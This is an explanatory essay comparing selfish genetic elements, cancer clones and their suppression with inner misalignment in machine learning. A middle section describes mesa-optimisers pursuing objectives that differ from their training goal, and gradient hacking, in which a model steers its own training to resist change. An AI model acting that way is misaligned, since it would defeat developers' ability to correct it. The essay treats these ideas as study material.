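Suppose a rare gene gets into 90% of a carrier's sex cells, and carriers have 20% fewer offspring than other animals. In a population of constant size, an average animal has two offspring. An ordinary gene carried in a single copy passes to half of them, or 2 × 0.5 = 1, so its frequency stays the same. The rare gene passes to 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44. At that rate, it would go from one in 10,000 gene copies to more than one in 100 in 13 generations, and it would make animals less fertile as it spread. A gene that reduced fertility just as much but got into only half of the sex cells would become a fifth less common each generation.

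The Price equation applies here if each animal is treated as a group of two gene copies. Selection between animals reduces the driver's frequency by 20% a generation, and the bias within carriers raises it by 64%, for a net gain of 44%. The driver gains within groups and loses between them, which is the reverse of the cooperators' situation. A driver this strong can spread when rare as long as it reduces its carriers' offspring by less than about 44%.

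*Segregation Distorter* is a driver in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. Its main component is a partly duplicated gene on chromosome 2. In males with one copy of the driver, it kills sperm that carry the other version of the chromosome if that version has enough copies of a repeated DNA sequence called *Responder*. In *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) crossed flies that had the target and no genes to block the driver, and all of the offspring inherited the driver. Despite this advantage, fewer than 10% of the copies of chromosome 2 in each wild population carry it.

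Few flies seem to have lost the target, so that probably doesn't explain the rarity. Chang and colleagues examined 90 inbred strains descended from flies in North Carolina, and only two appeared to have too few repeats for the driver to work. Of the other 88, 74 carried something that reduced the driver's share of the offspring to below 90%. (The paper's abstract gives a lower count of 52 strains with suppressors out of the 90.) The suppressors were on several chromosomes, so flies seem to have evolved them more than once.

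Males with both the driver and one suppressor on the X chromosome averaged 225 offspring, compared with 104 for males with the driver alone. This advantage would strongly favor the suppressor's spread wherever the driver is present. Chang and colleagues conclude that suppressors, together with the driver's known harmful effects, probably explain its rarity. The history is less certain, because suppressors are also common in some populations without the driver, such as one in Texas, and may have existed before the driver arrived.

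### The parliament of genes

A gene on a different chromosome from the driver still gets into only half of the surviving sex cells, so it gains nothing from the drive, but it passes on fewer copies when its carrier has fewer offspring. Any mutation in such a gene that restores fair meiosis will therefore tend to spread. There are thousands of these genes and only a few that benefit from the drive. The biologist Egbert Leigh called this the parliament of genes, by analogy with a majority that outvotes a small faction.

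*Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* tests the idea with mathematical models. Suppressors were more likely to evolve against large distortions than small ones, but selection among drivers favours those that distort more. Drivers therefore tend to get stronger until suppressors spread against them, and the drivers that escape suppression mostly do little harm.

Small distortions can last because chance can outweigh selection against them. *Fruit of Preterition* (2026), a post on how selection produces individuals out of cooperating parts, gives a rough rule that in a population of N, selection can't reliably act on a fitness difference smaller than about 1/N. If there are a million competing parts but only 10,000 wholes, a change might give a part an advantage of between one in a million and one in 10,000 while doing equal damage to the whole. Selection among the parts will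 favour that change, but selection among the wholes won't reliably remove it.

The parliamentary analogy makes the genes that suppress drivers seem more public-spirited than the evidence supports. *Mendel's First Law* (Veller, 2022) found in a model that suppressors spread faster the closer they are to the driver on the chromosome, although stronger drive shifts the advantage towards distant ones. *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry* (Bravo Núñez, Lange and Zanders, 2018) examined a yeast driver that makes both a poison and an antidote. The poison reaches all the spores, but the antidote protects only those that inherit the driver. The driver's suppressor makes only an antidote, which rescues only the spores that inherit the suppressor, so it gains a transmission advantage of its own as it weakens the driver.

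Suppression isn't guaranteed either. According to *Ancient gene drives*, some drivers have stayed at stable frequencies for what may be hundreds of thousands of years, without taking over or disappearing.

Recombination, the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes during meiosis, gives genomes a more general defence. Elmore (2025), in *Genes did misalignment first*, calls it "the major genetic alignment technology" because it keeps changing which genes are inherited together. Elmore compares this to moving staff between teams before they drift from the organisation's aims.

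In *Segregation Distorter*, the killer gene must sit on a chromosome without the target, or it will destroy the sperm that carry it. Recombination would break up this combination, but many chromosomes with the killer gene have inversions, long reversed segments that prevent recombination. Harmful mutations build up in these segments because they can't recombine.

### Objectives that training cannot tell apart

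A part can also acquire an objective of its own without copying itself. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes how this could happen in machine learning, where an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters until the model scores well. The paper calls the algorithm the *base optimiser* and the criterion behind the score the *base objective*. The trained model might itself search through possible plans or actions and pick the ones that do best by some internal criterion. Such a model is a *mesa-optimiser*, and its internal criterion is its *mesa-objective*.

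On this definition, an optimiser has to search. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because its designer, not the cap, searched for a shape that would keep water in the bottle. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimiser" for a whole trained network that has learned to search, and they warn against picturing it as a small agent hiding inside the network.

The goal can then get lost in two ways. The base objective may be a poor proxy for what the programmers want, as tails were for dead rats. Hubinger and colleagues call closing this gap *outer alignment*. The mesa-objective may also differ from the base objective, even if the base objective is perfect. Closing that gap is *inner alignment*.

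Suppose a programmer rewards a model for reaching the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. A model that searches for doors will score the same as one that searches for red things. If a later maze has blue doors and other objects that are red, the model that searches for red things may navigate competently to the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues call this model *pseudo-aligned* because its objective matches the base objective in training but not everywhere else.

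Training adjusts a model based on its behaviour, without directly checking which objective produced that behaviour. It can therefore fail to separate objectives that the training data would distinguish in principle. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that turns on a lamp ten seconds later, with a reward whenever the lamp is on. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But a model that maximises button presses will behave exactly like one that maximises lamplight, so both get the same score.

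#### Why a search, and why a different objective

Training has no need to produce a search if simple rules will do, as they do for tic-tac-toe. Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to argue that searching pays off when a system must handle many different situations. Training has a fixed amount of optimisation to spend, P. It can spend some of this, f(x), on building a search of power x, and must divide the rest among N situations. The total for each situation is

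(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and building a search of power 10 uses 100 of it. With five situations, each gets 190 with the search and 200 without it. With 100 situations, each gets 19 with the search and 10 without it. The model exaggerates the benefit of search by assuming that every situation needs a completely different policy, but it explains why search is more useful when situations are more varied.

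The mesa-objective may differ from the base objective because a simpler objective is easier to pursue. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To learn not to stub its toe, the child would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing 20 years later. A child who wants to avoid pain would learn much faster. Garrabrant and Demski, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that an inner search is useful only if it simplifies the original problem, so its objective will tend to be a good rule of thumb. For example, if the base optimiser's objective is pizza, the inner optimiser's objective might be kneading dough.

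People are the usual example of such a mismatch. Evolution selected human brains for reproductive success, but people pursue food, company and sex, and many choose not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an evocative analogy and say they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. The analogy shows at most that one optimising process can produce another with different objectives, and it is little evidence of how often training does so.

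**Selection within the carrier favours a meiotic driver over a fair gene, but training does not favour a model that seeks red things over one that seeks doors.** The driver's advantage grows the more it distorts. The two models score the same, so which one emerges depends on other influences, such as how simple each is to represent. Adding blue doors to the training mazes would therefore favour the model that seeks doors, whereas a better measure of a fly's health would not stop a gene that kills rival sperm.

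### Parts that steer the search

The comparison with meiotic drive gets closer if a part of a system can influence the process that selects it. John Wentworth describes how that might start by accident in *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020). "Demon" is a colourful name for whatever ends up steering the process. (Hubinger and colleagues had wanted to replace the similar term "optimization daemon", partly because it made the thing sound human.)

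In Wentworth's account, a process searches for improvements but covers only some of the possibilities, such as small changes to what already exists. Some feature of the system happens to affect which changes the process tries or keeps. If the feature makes its own survival more likely, it will still be there to influence the next round. Variants of the feature that steer the search more effectively then displace the others, and the search responds more and more to them and less to its original objective.

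In his company example, the original objective is profit. Staff suggest actions, and managers choose among them using limited knowledge and their own incentives. Some actions make a manager look good without earning the company much. A few of these also change how the company evaluates managers, for example by replacing a measure that exposed poor results. Managers can then look good more easily without making a profit, and those who benefit have more say over the next change. If this happens often enough, what the company does no longer depends on what would make money.

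Another of his examples is a gene that biases its carriers towards having sons, making the population more and more male until it dies out. This can happen if the gene is on the Y chromosome. Fathers pass the Y only to sons, so a gene there gains nothing from daughters, however scarce they are. One reader doubted the example because most genes with this effect would do worse as males became more common and daughters more valuable.

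#### Is it a rival optimiser or just a rut?

Several readers of Wentworth's essay questioned whether it described anything new. Search processes often get stuck at a *local optimum*, a point from which every small change makes things worse. One commenter asked how a demon differs from an ordinary pit that a rolling ball can't escape. Another objected that a self-reinforcing loop isn't the same as an optimiser.

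Wentworth's answer was to look for competition between the features that steer a ball. If the ball falls into the first deep pit it reaches, there has been no comparison between pits. If ridges keep pushing the ball in different directions, and those that control its path better repeatedly prevail, a second selection process is at work, with a different result from the first. He admitted that he couldn't quantify the conditions that produce such competition.

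The objection therefore holds for some of the examples. Eurisko, an early AI program that invented rules of thumb, rated each rule partly by the useful discoveries credited to it. One rule worked by adding its name to the credits for other rules' discoveries. The commenter who raised the case doubted that anything would have displaced this rule if the program had kept running, and took that as a sign that the program was merely stuck.

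The bad bonus scheme in the manager example could be a local optimum that nobody gets around to changing. But if managers keep proposing new schemes, and the ones that best protect the people who approve them survive, the company contains a second selection process. The two cases may look the same in any one year's accounts, so telling them apart takes a record of which proposals were approved and what they had in common.

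AI researchers use the term *gradient hacking* for a model, or part of one, that influences its own training to protect or spread itself. The name comes from gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly changes a model's parameters in the direction that seems to improve its score. Elmore distinguishes two versions. In the first, a mesa-optimiser works out that training might change its objective and acts to prevent that. In the second, which requires no understanding, some circuits happen to resist change, perhaps because disturbing them lowers the score, and so persist. Elmore compares the second version to meiotic drive, but labels the comparison with biology as speculation.

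Elmore notes that gradient descent has no direct counterpart to recombination, so nothing routinely separates parts that have come to protect one another. A commenter suggested that *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network during training, might disrupt such arrangements, but worried that it might instead favour arrangements with built-in backups.

Developers have an advantage over a company or a fly population because a program searching offline can return to a saved copy or start again from a random point, as a reader of Wentworth's essay pointed out. A company can restore its old bonus rules, but it can't recover the years it spent under the new ones. A part that steers a program's search can still waste computing time, but it can't trap the search permanently if someone notices and restarts it.

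## Cancer: cells selected for their own replication

A tumour forms when a lineage of cells keeps multiplying although the body doesn't need more of them. Doctors call it cancer once it invades the surrounding tissue or spreads to other organs. This often takes decades, during which mutation and selection among the body's cells gradually remove the controls that kept those cells useful to the body.

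### Signals that tie a cell to the body

A cell responds to the molecules that reach it and the neighbouring cells it touches. These signals serve as proxies for what the whole body needs, which the cell cannot measure. Growth factors bind to receptors on the cell's surface and set off a chain of reactions inside the cell that can end in division. One enzyme in that chain, PI3K, responds to insulin and other growth factors. According to *Organismal metabolism regulates the expansion of oncogenic PIK3CA mutant clones*, it helps control a cell's survival and metabolism as well as its division.

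Other signals limit growth. Normal cells in a laboratory dish stop dividing once neighbouring cells crowd them on all sides, a response called contact inhibition. In a tissue, contact is reasonable evidence that there is no gap to fill. Damage, infection and certain signals from other cells can also trigger apoptosis, in which a cell dismantles itself.

Some mutations in *PIK3CA*, a gene for part of the enzyme PI3K, make the enzyme overactive, so the cell behaves as if growth factors were plentiful. Tumour cells can also stimulate each other. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* (Capp, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes brain tumours in which cells with a mutated growth-factor receptor release two molecules that switch on the normal version of that receptor in neighbouring cells.

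Other mutations disable a signal that restrains growth. The gene *TP53* normally helps stop damaged cells from dividing or trigger apoptosis (programmed cell death), so a cell without a working copy may keep dividing despite the damage.

Mutations can promote cancer by activating genes called oncogenes or by disabling genes called tumour suppressors. Bozic, Antal and colleagues (2009), in *Accumulation of driver and passenger mutations during tumor progression*, assumed about 100 of each. They estimated that a mutation could disable a typical tumour suppressor at about 200 positions in its DNA but activate a typical oncogene at only about 10. On those figures, most of the possible mutations that help a tumour grow do so by disabling a tumour suppressor.

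### Five kinds of cooperation and how they fail

A body needs its cells to do more than limit how often they divide. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) lists five "foundations" of multicellular life and, for each, a form of cheating that breaks it.

| Foundation | What cells normally do | Form of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Proliferation inhibition | Divide only when signals permit it | Uncontrolled division |
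| Controlled cell death | Die when damaged, infected or surplus | Surviving when they should die |
| Division of labour | Specialise in the work of their tissue | Failing to specialise, and forming disorganised masses |
| Resource allocation and transport | Share oxygen and nutrients | Taking more than their share, for example by causing new blood vessels to grow towards them |
| Maintenance of the extracellular environment | Maintain the protein scaffolding between cells and clear away waste | Destroying the scaffolding, which lets them invade |

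Aktipis and colleagues define cheating as breaking shared rules in a way that gives the cheater an advantage in survival or reproduction. Under this definition, the rules include behaviour that genes encode, and the cheating doesn't have to be a strategy.

Complex multicellular life has evolved at least seven times, in animals, plants, fungi and several groups of algae, so Aktipis and colleagues could look for the same failures in lineages that evolved cooperation independently. They found reports of unspecialised, disorganised cell masses in every form of multicellularity. The standard list of cancer's "hallmarks" nonetheless leaves out failure to specialise.

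Much of this evidence is indirect because it relies on what the growths look like. In earthworms, for example, Aktipis and colleagues took the many blood vessels in certain muscle tumours as a sign of cheating over resources. The vessels suggest that the tumours were well supplied, but not that other cells were deprived as a result.

### Clonal evolution

The classic account of how one lineage can accumulate so many failures is the pathologist Peter Nowell's *The Clonal Evolution of Tumor Cell Populations* (1976), though he credits earlier researchers with much of the idea. The process starts with a change in one normal cell that partly frees it from growth control and gives it an advantage over its neighbours. Its descendants form a *clone*, sometimes after a long delay. Cells in the clone make more genetic errors than normal cells, so new variants keep appearing.

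Nearly all variants die out, because their metabolism suffers or because the immune system destroys them. Occasionally, one multiplies faster than the normal cells and the rest of the clone, and its descendants become the majority. The process then repeats among those descendants. After many rounds, the tumour may grow without hormones it once needed, invade other tissue or survive treatment that killed earlier tumour cells. Tumours also come to differ from each other, because which variants do best depends on local conditions.

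Nowell had good evidence that most tumours start from one cell. Women have two X chromosomes, but each cell uses only one. Some women carry a different version of an enzyme's gene on each X, so their normal tissues mix cells that make one version of the enzyme with cells that make the other. In their tumours, all the cells typically made the same version.

The evidence for the later rounds was weaker. A series of virus-induced rat tumours tended to gain an extra chromosome 7, then a 13, then a 12, and the cells became less specialised as the chromosomes accumulated. But most researchers had examined each tumour only once, and Nowell acknowledged that the correlation between abnormal chromosomes and malignancy didn't prove that one caused the other.

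### How far a 1% advantage goes

Suppose that every four days, each cell in a mutant lineage has a 50.5% chance of dividing in two and a 49.5% chance of dying or permanently stopping division. The lineage then grows by an average of 1% every four days, because 2 × 0.505 = 1.01. Bozic and colleagues used this kind of model, and cells in colorectal cancer divide roughly every four days.

Most such lineages disappear while they are still small. Let q be the probability that a lineage starting from one cell eventually dies out. This happens if the first cell dies, or if it divides and both daughters' lineages die out, so

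q = 0.495 + 0.505q²

The relevant solution is q = 0.495/0.505, or about 0.98, so only about 2% of new mutants with this advantage escape early loss, even though each is fitter than its neighbours.

At 1% compound growth, one cell becomes a billion after about 2,080 rounds, or 23 years. This is an average over all lineages, including the 98% that die out. The surviving lineages are about 50 times larger than that average, so they reach a billion cells after about 1,690 rounds, or 18.5 years.

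Researchers commonly assume that a tumour of one cubic centimetre contains a billion cells. Del Monte (2009), in *Does the cell number 10⁹ still really fit one gram of tumor tissue?*, argues that 100 million is more realistic for most tumours. On that count, a surviving lineage would reach one cubic centimetre after about 16 years.

Real tumours speed up because they acquire further *driver* mutations, which give a cell a growth advantage. (*Passenger* mutations don't affect growth but are copied along with the drivers.) Bozic and colleagues assumed one new driver per 100,000 cell divisions and a 1% advantage per driver. In their model, the first cell to gain a second driver and leave a surviving lineage appears after 8.3 years on average, when the clone has roughly 100,000 cells. A third driver takes only 4.5 more years, because cells with two drivers grow about twice as fast.

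To estimate the advantage in real tumours, Bozic and colleagues compared the numbers of drivers and passengers in 14 brain cancers and 9 pancreatic cancers. Passengers accumulate at a steady rate, so their number indicates how long the drivers took to appear. The estimate was about 0.5% per driver for both types of cancer. It depends on the assumed mutation rate, but making that rate ten times higher or lower only changed the estimate to 0.32% or 0.65%. With a 0.5% advantage, the second driver takes about 15 years to appear.

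These times are plausible for at least one cancer. *Modeling tumor evolutionary dynamics* reports estimates for seven patients with pancreatic cancer that had spread. On average, the cell that founded the tumour's main clone was born 11.7 years after the tumour started. The cell that founded the metastasis analysed was born 6.8 years later, and the patients died 2.7 years after that.

Chance can make individual tumours differ greatly from the averages. Bozic and colleagues simulated six patients with identical settings. In one, the tumour had fewer than 100,000 cells and no second driver mutation after 20 years. In another, the second driver appeared after two years, and by 20 years the tumour would have weighed kilograms.

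### Mutant clones in healthy tissue

If tumours start as small clones with a slight advantage, people without cancer should have many of them. In the 1990s, researchers staining sun-exposed skin found patches of a few hundred cells with *TP53* mutations (recounted in Martincorena, 2019, *Somatic mutation and clonal expansions in human tissues*). Sequencing has since shown that mutant clones are much more common than those patches suggested.

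In normal eyelid skin, 18–32% of cells carried driver mutations favoured by selection, at a density of about 140 per square centimetre. *From chronic airway injury to lung cancer*, which reviews these studies, gives even higher figures for the oesophagus, where mutations in the gene *NOTCH1* affected 12–80% of cells in older donors and *TP53* mutations affected 2–37%. The oesophagus study covered only nine people, aged 20 to 75, but it included 844 tissue samples. *Mutations in normal tissues* adds that the oesophagus has about a tenth as many mutations as skin, but more of them in cancer genes. The number of mutations alone therefore can't explain how far mutant clones spread.

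*Spatiotemporal Analysis of Molecular Continuity in Pathogenesis of Squamous Cell Carcinoma* reports that favoured clones cover less than 10% of the oesophagus in people in their twenties but may cover as much as 80% in people over 60. Mutant clones cover far less of the stomach, about 8% of its lining by age 60, according to *The somatic mutation landscape of normal gastric epithelium*.

The largest of these studies used cheek swabs that 1,042 volunteers sent in by post. *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale* (Lawson, Abascal and colleagues, 2025) found about 62,000 driver mutations in the swabs. In older people, 10–20% of the cells lining the mouth carried at least one. Most of the clones were tiny, and the researchers detected about 95% of the mutations in only one DNA molecule each.

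To detect selection, Lawson and colleagues compared mutations that change a protein with mutations in the same gene that don't. If changing the protein didn't affect how many descendants a cell left, the two kinds would appear in the proportions expected by chance. They found an excess of protein-changing mutations in 46 genes, which means that cells with those mutations left more descendants. Selection also removed some mutations. In 17 genes that cells need to survive, mutations that cut the protein short were 69% as common as expected.

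*Homeostasis limits keratinocyte evolution* (Schenck, Kim and colleagues, 2022) offers a different explanation for large clones. In its simulation of skin, many mutations were widespread simply because they had arisen early in life, so a clone's size shouldn't be treated as proof of an advantage. Timing doesn't explain the results from the mouth, though, because age should increase both kinds of mutation equally.

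### Why most clones never become tumours

Ducasse, Arnal and colleagues (2015) write in *Cancer* that most people carry precancerous growths or small contained tumours in organs such as the prostate, thyroid or lungs, and that these often never become malignant. Microscopic clones are far more common, so the chance that any one clone becomes a cancer must be tiny.

One reason is that a single driver is rarely enough. *Quantifying Clonal and Subclonal Passenger Mutations in Cancer Evolution* reports that a tumour usually has two to eight. In the model by Bozic and colleagues, a polyp (a small growth on the lining of the bowel) has about a 0.1% chance of containing a cell with ten drivers after 20 years. With 1,000 polyps, the chance that at least one contains such a cell is 63%. This helps explain why people who inherit a condition that causes thousands of polyps nearly always need treatment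 to avoid cancer.

Lack of space and nutrients also stops clones. The outer layer of healthy skin has a fixed area, so a clone there can spread only by displacing its neighbours, and it loses its advantage once they have equally good mutations. A solid tumour can't grow beyond one or two millimetres across without its own blood vessels. Reiter, Bozic and colleagues (2012), in *The effect of one additional driver mutation on tumor progression*, modelled tumours that stall at a fixed size until a new driver mutation removes the limit. In one example, a tumour took an average of 46 years to become detectable, or 70 with a different mutation rate.

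**The mutations that help a clone spread through normal tissue are often not the ones that make a tumour.** Lawson and colleagues estimated that *NOTCH1* drivers are present in about 10% of mouth cells at ages 65–85, and *NOTCH1* mutations occur in 16% of head and neck cancers. If these mutations greatly increased the risk of cancer, they should be much more common in the cancers than in normal cells. *TP53* drivers, by contrast, are present in about 3% of the normal cells, while *TP53* mutations occur in 69% of the cancers. Some tumours may acquire the *TP53* mutation after they have started growing, so this comparison doesn't establish that the tumours began in *TP53* clones.

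In the oesophagus, *NOTCH1* mutations may even be protective. Abby, Dentro and colleagues (2023) found that they help mutant clones spread through normal tissue but impair tumour growth (*Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium but impair tumor growth*). Such a clone fits the definition of cheating, because it spreads at its neighbours' expense, but the body may be no worse off.

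Conversely, some mutations that are common in cancer seem to give cells little advantage in normal tissue. *Genetic evolution of keratinocytes to cutaneous squamous cell carcinoma* reports that *CDKN2A* mutations are rare in normal skin but common in skin cancers, and Lawson and colleagues found little or no selection for them in the normal mouth. Two genes that help immune cells recognise a tumour, *HLA-A* and *B2M*, show a similar pattern in the mouth. Losing them probably helps a cell only once there is a tumour for immune cells to attack. *Haploinsufficient phenotypes promote selection of PTEN and ARID1A-deficient clones in human colon* concludes that selection in normal tissue is a poor guide to which mutations drive cancer.

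### Fake signals, ignored signals and the death of the host

Growth signals fit the proxy scheme well. The goal is the body's survival and reproduction, the proxy is the set of signals a cell receives, and the overseeing system is the surrounding tissue. A cell that sends its neighbours growth signals when the tissue needs no new cells is like a villager outside Hanoi who delivered the tail of a live rat. The tissue still responds to the signals even though they no longer reflect a need.

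A different problem arises when a cell stops depending on the signal. Some tumours of hormone-producing glands at first need a particular hormone to grow and later grow without it. By then, even a hormone level that tracked the body's needs perfectly would have no effect on the tumour. The cells' success depends on how many surviving daughter cells they leave, which is no longer tied to the proxy. In terms of the Price equation, selection within the body favours these cells, while selection between bodies opposes them.

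Words such as "cheating" and "selfish" can wrongly suggest that a tumour plans, that its mutations arise because they would be useful to it, or that a cancer cell disobeys an instruction. A cell with overactive PI3K responds to its internal chemistry much as a normal cell would if growth factors were abundant.

A meiotic driver that gets into 90% of a fly's sperm can spread through flies for thousands of generations, but a tumour usually dies with its host and leaves no descendants, even if it has outgrown neighbouring cells for 20 years. Each new tumour has to evolve from normal cells again, in a body that has inherited defences improved over many generations.

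The exceptions are transmissible cancers, whose living cells pass from one host to another. Tasmanian devils spread a facial tumour by biting each other, and dogs spread a genital tumour by mating. The dog tumour has outlived the animal it began in by thousands of years. These lineages are in effect parasites, and they can keep adaptations that an ordinary tumour would lose when its host died.

### Does cancer begin with a cheating cell?

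Bertolaso and Dieli (2017), in *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*, argue that selection among cells explains less about cancer than its supporters believe. They accept that selection matters once a tumour is spreading, but suspect that researchers have assumed it also operates in the earliest stages, where competition between cells was hard to show. The newer sequencing studies have weakened this objection because they detect selection in tissue that looks entirely normal. *NOTCH1* still supports a narrower version of the objection, since a mutation can help cells outcompete their neighbours early on without leading towards cancer.

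They also question whether selection creates the abilities of cancer cells. Natural selection can build a complex organ by accumulating many small improvements, but tumours often use abilities already in the genome, such as causing blood vessels to grow or moving as certain embryonic cells do. Melanoma cells can become resistant to the drug vemurafenib through one small change, the loss of some segments of a gene's product. A cell's success may also depend more on its position and food supply than on its own traits. These points count against the idea that selection creates new abilities in tumours, but it could still determine which cells use the existing ones and how common those cells become.

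The *tissue organisation field theory*, developed by the biologists Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein, holds that cells multiply by default and that the organisation of the surrounding tissue restrains them. On this view, cancer begins when interactions between a tissue's working cells and its supporting cells go wrong, and mutations aren't required. The system overseeing the cells fails first, so the remedy would be to repair the tissue, and the cells might then behave normally again.

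Some evidence supports this kind of reversal. Bertolaso and Dieli cite studies in which cancer cells developed normally after researchers put them in a normal environment, including a 1975 experiment that produced healthy mice partly from malignant cells. Nowell, who also knew of such cases, thought reversal was most likely in tumours with nearly normal chromosomes and much less likely after many rounds of selection. However, Bertolaso and Dieli report that some cancer cells developed apparently normally despite their genetic defects, and that certain metastases returned to normal, especially when the surrounding tissue was normal. A cell's surroundings can therefore sometimes override its mutations, but this doesn't show that the cancer began without mutations.

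Inherited cancers are hard to explain with a theory in which cancer needs no mutations. People who inherit a faulty copy of the *RB1* gene are at high risk of retinoblastoma, a cancer of the eye. Bertolaso and Dieli concede that a genetic account of such cancers seems inescapable, though they think it works only in the context of the tissue. The frequency of *TP53* mutations in head and neck cancers is also hard to explain if mutations are only a by-product of disorganised tissue.

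The condition of the tissue affects which clones spread. In the stomach, for example, mutant clones are significantly more common where inflammation is severe and chronic. It seems that mutations supply the variants and the tissue largely determines which of them have an advantage. Damaged tissue can therefore favour cells that would have stayed rare in healthy tissue.

### Cooperation inside tumours

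Cancer cells that exploit the rest of the body often help each other. Capp and colleagues describe a breast cancer model in which one group of cells needed a growth signal from another group to grow fully. In a mouse model of lung cancer, two types of cell formed metastases only together. In some other tumours, mobile cells break down the surrounding scaffolding, and less mobile cells follow them through the gap.

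This is puzzling if cheating means giving up cooperation altogether, but less so if a cell can break the body's rules and still benefit other tumour cells, much as the rat farmers around Hanoi could trade with each other while defrauding the city. That still doesn't explain why a tumour cell would keep using resources to help its neighbours, when a cell that saved them could multiply faster.

Capp and colleagues consider several explanations for why a cancer cell would help others. The help may be a by-product of something the cell does for itself, in which case the cell gives up nothing by helping. Neighbouring tumour cells are often close relatives, so a cell that helps them may be helping copies of its own genes. Cancer cells may also reuse cooperative behaviour that the genome already contains for healthy tissue. Reusing existing behaviour would be fast, which matters because cooperation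 in an ordinary tumour has to appear within one host's lifetime.

Cooperation among tumour cells also allows new cheats to arise. If some cells release a substance that attracts blood vessels, others can use the blood supply without making the substance. These cheats may multiply faster than the cells they depend on, and Capp and colleagues note that the cheats could even drive the cooperating cells to extinction.

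## How bodies hold cancer in check

Mutant clones in healthy tissue far outnumber tumours, partly because a clone must get past several defences to become a cancer. Some defences keep a cheating lineage of cells out of the next generation, and the rest restrain it within the body where it arises.

| Defence | What triggers it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Starting life as one cell | Nothing, since it happens in every generation | Gives all the cells in a new body the same genes |
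| Separate reproductive cells | Signals in the early embryo | Keeps mutations in other tissues out of eggs and sperm |
| Limits on division | A cell's position and its number of past divisions | Leaves few cells that can keep dividing for long |
| DNA repair and p53 | Damaged DNA | Repairs the damage, halts division or kills the cell |
| Immune surveillance | Unfamiliar molecules on a cell's surface | Kills the cell |

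### Keeping cheats out of the next generation

Each body grows from a single fertilised egg, a bottleneck that helps selection favour cooperation between cells. *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) explains that a body grown from a selfish mutant would consist entirely of selfish cells and would lose out to bodies made of cooperative ones.

Many animals also separate their reproductive cells from the rest early in life. This happens after four rounds of cell division in the roundworm *C. elegans* and several weeks after fertilisation in humans. After that, a new mutation in a skin or bowel cell cannot be passed on through an egg or sperm. When researchers removed the precursors of the reproductive cells from eight-cell worm embryos and 16-cell sea urchin embryos, the animals developed normally but their gonads contained no eggs or sperm.

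This separation doesn't stop selection among the reproductive cells. The stem cells that produce sperm keep dividing throughout a man's life, and some mutations make them multiply faster by changing how they respond to growth signals. Sperm with these mutations therefore become more common as men age. In children who inherit them, the mutations cause developmental disorders, because the altered response is harmful in a fetus. Every cell in an affected child carries the mutation, which exposes the mutation to selection between people.

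Howe and colleagues question how necessary these defences are, citing animals that lack one or both. *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, usually reproduces by growing a bud of many cells that breaks off, and some flatworms reproduce by splitting in two. Hydras, sponges and flatworms also keep cells throughout life that can produce either ordinary tissue or reproductive cells, and some starfish can regrow lost gonads. Only a few major groups, including vertebrates and molluscs, are known to separate their reproductive cells early and strictly.

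If these two defences were essential, species that lack them should be full of cheating cells. But for decades laboratories have kept strains of one flatworm that reproduce only by splitting, and the worms seem to function as well as their sexual relatives. Howe and colleagues conclude that open conflict among cells is rare even where theory allows it. The evidence is thin, though, because hardly anyone has tracked competing cell lineages in these animals. Some supposedly asexual populations may also occasionally have sex, and even a rare single-cell stage might be enough to remove cheating cells.

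Experiments on hydras help show what starting from a single cell prevents. For *De novo evolution of transmissible tumours in hydra* (2024), Tissot, Meliani and colleagues collected hydras from a French lake, fed some of them heavily to encourage tumours, and then bred from the buds of animals with tumours. The share of buds that developed tumours rose from 35% in the first generation to 84% in the fourth. Only five of 74 buds from tumour-free parents did.

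In two older laboratory lines of hydra, parents have passed tumours to their buds for more than 15 years, and the affected hydras typically have about ten tentacles instead of six. Boutry, Rieu and colleagues (2025), in *First evidence for the evolution of host manipulation by tumors*, grafted tissue from these tumours into healthy hydras. The recipients grew about 45% more new tentacles than hydras that received healthy tissue. Tissue from recent, spontaneous tumours had no such effect. Hydras that grew more tentacles also produced more buds, so a tumour that causes extra tentacles probably spreads to more offspring. A body can work without starting from a single cell, but a tumour can then become a parasite that adapts over many generations of hosts.

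### Limiting division and responding to damage

A mutation can spread only if the cell that carries it keeps dividing. In tissues that constantly renew themselves, such as the lining of the bowel, a small number of stem cells divide for years. Most of their descendants divide a few times, do their work and fall away, taking new mutations with them. *Principles of cooperation across systems* (Aktipis, 2015) describes this arrangement as a way for the body to suppress evolution among its cells, since it leaves few lineages that can compete for long.

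Some species also limit how many times a cell lineage can divide. Chromosomes end in protective caps called telomeres, which shorten each time a cell divides unless the enzyme telomerase rebuilds them. Without telomerase, a lineage eventually stops dividing. *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (Dujon, Biro and colleagues, 2025) reports that rodent species weighing more than 10 kilograms suppress telomerase in their body tissues. Naked mole rats are small but live unusually long, and their cells stop dividing especially quickly when they touch neighbouring cells.

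Damaged DNA activates repair enzymes and p53, the protein encoded by the gene *TP53*. Damage is an imperfect proxy for danger. A broken chromosome can trigger the death of a cell that would have been harmless. But once a cell has copied a mutation cleanly, the altered DNA no longer looks damaged.

### Immune surveillance and immunoediting

Nearly all cells display fragments of their own proteins on their surface, held there by molecules called MHC class I. T cells, a type of immune cell, kill cells whose fragments they recognise as foreign, and a mutated protein can produce such a fragment. *Immunological surveillance against cancer across mammals* (2025) found lower cancer mortality in mammal species with more MHC class I genes. This correlation fits the idea that displaying a wider variety of fragments helps T cells find tumours, though other differences between species could contribute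 to it.

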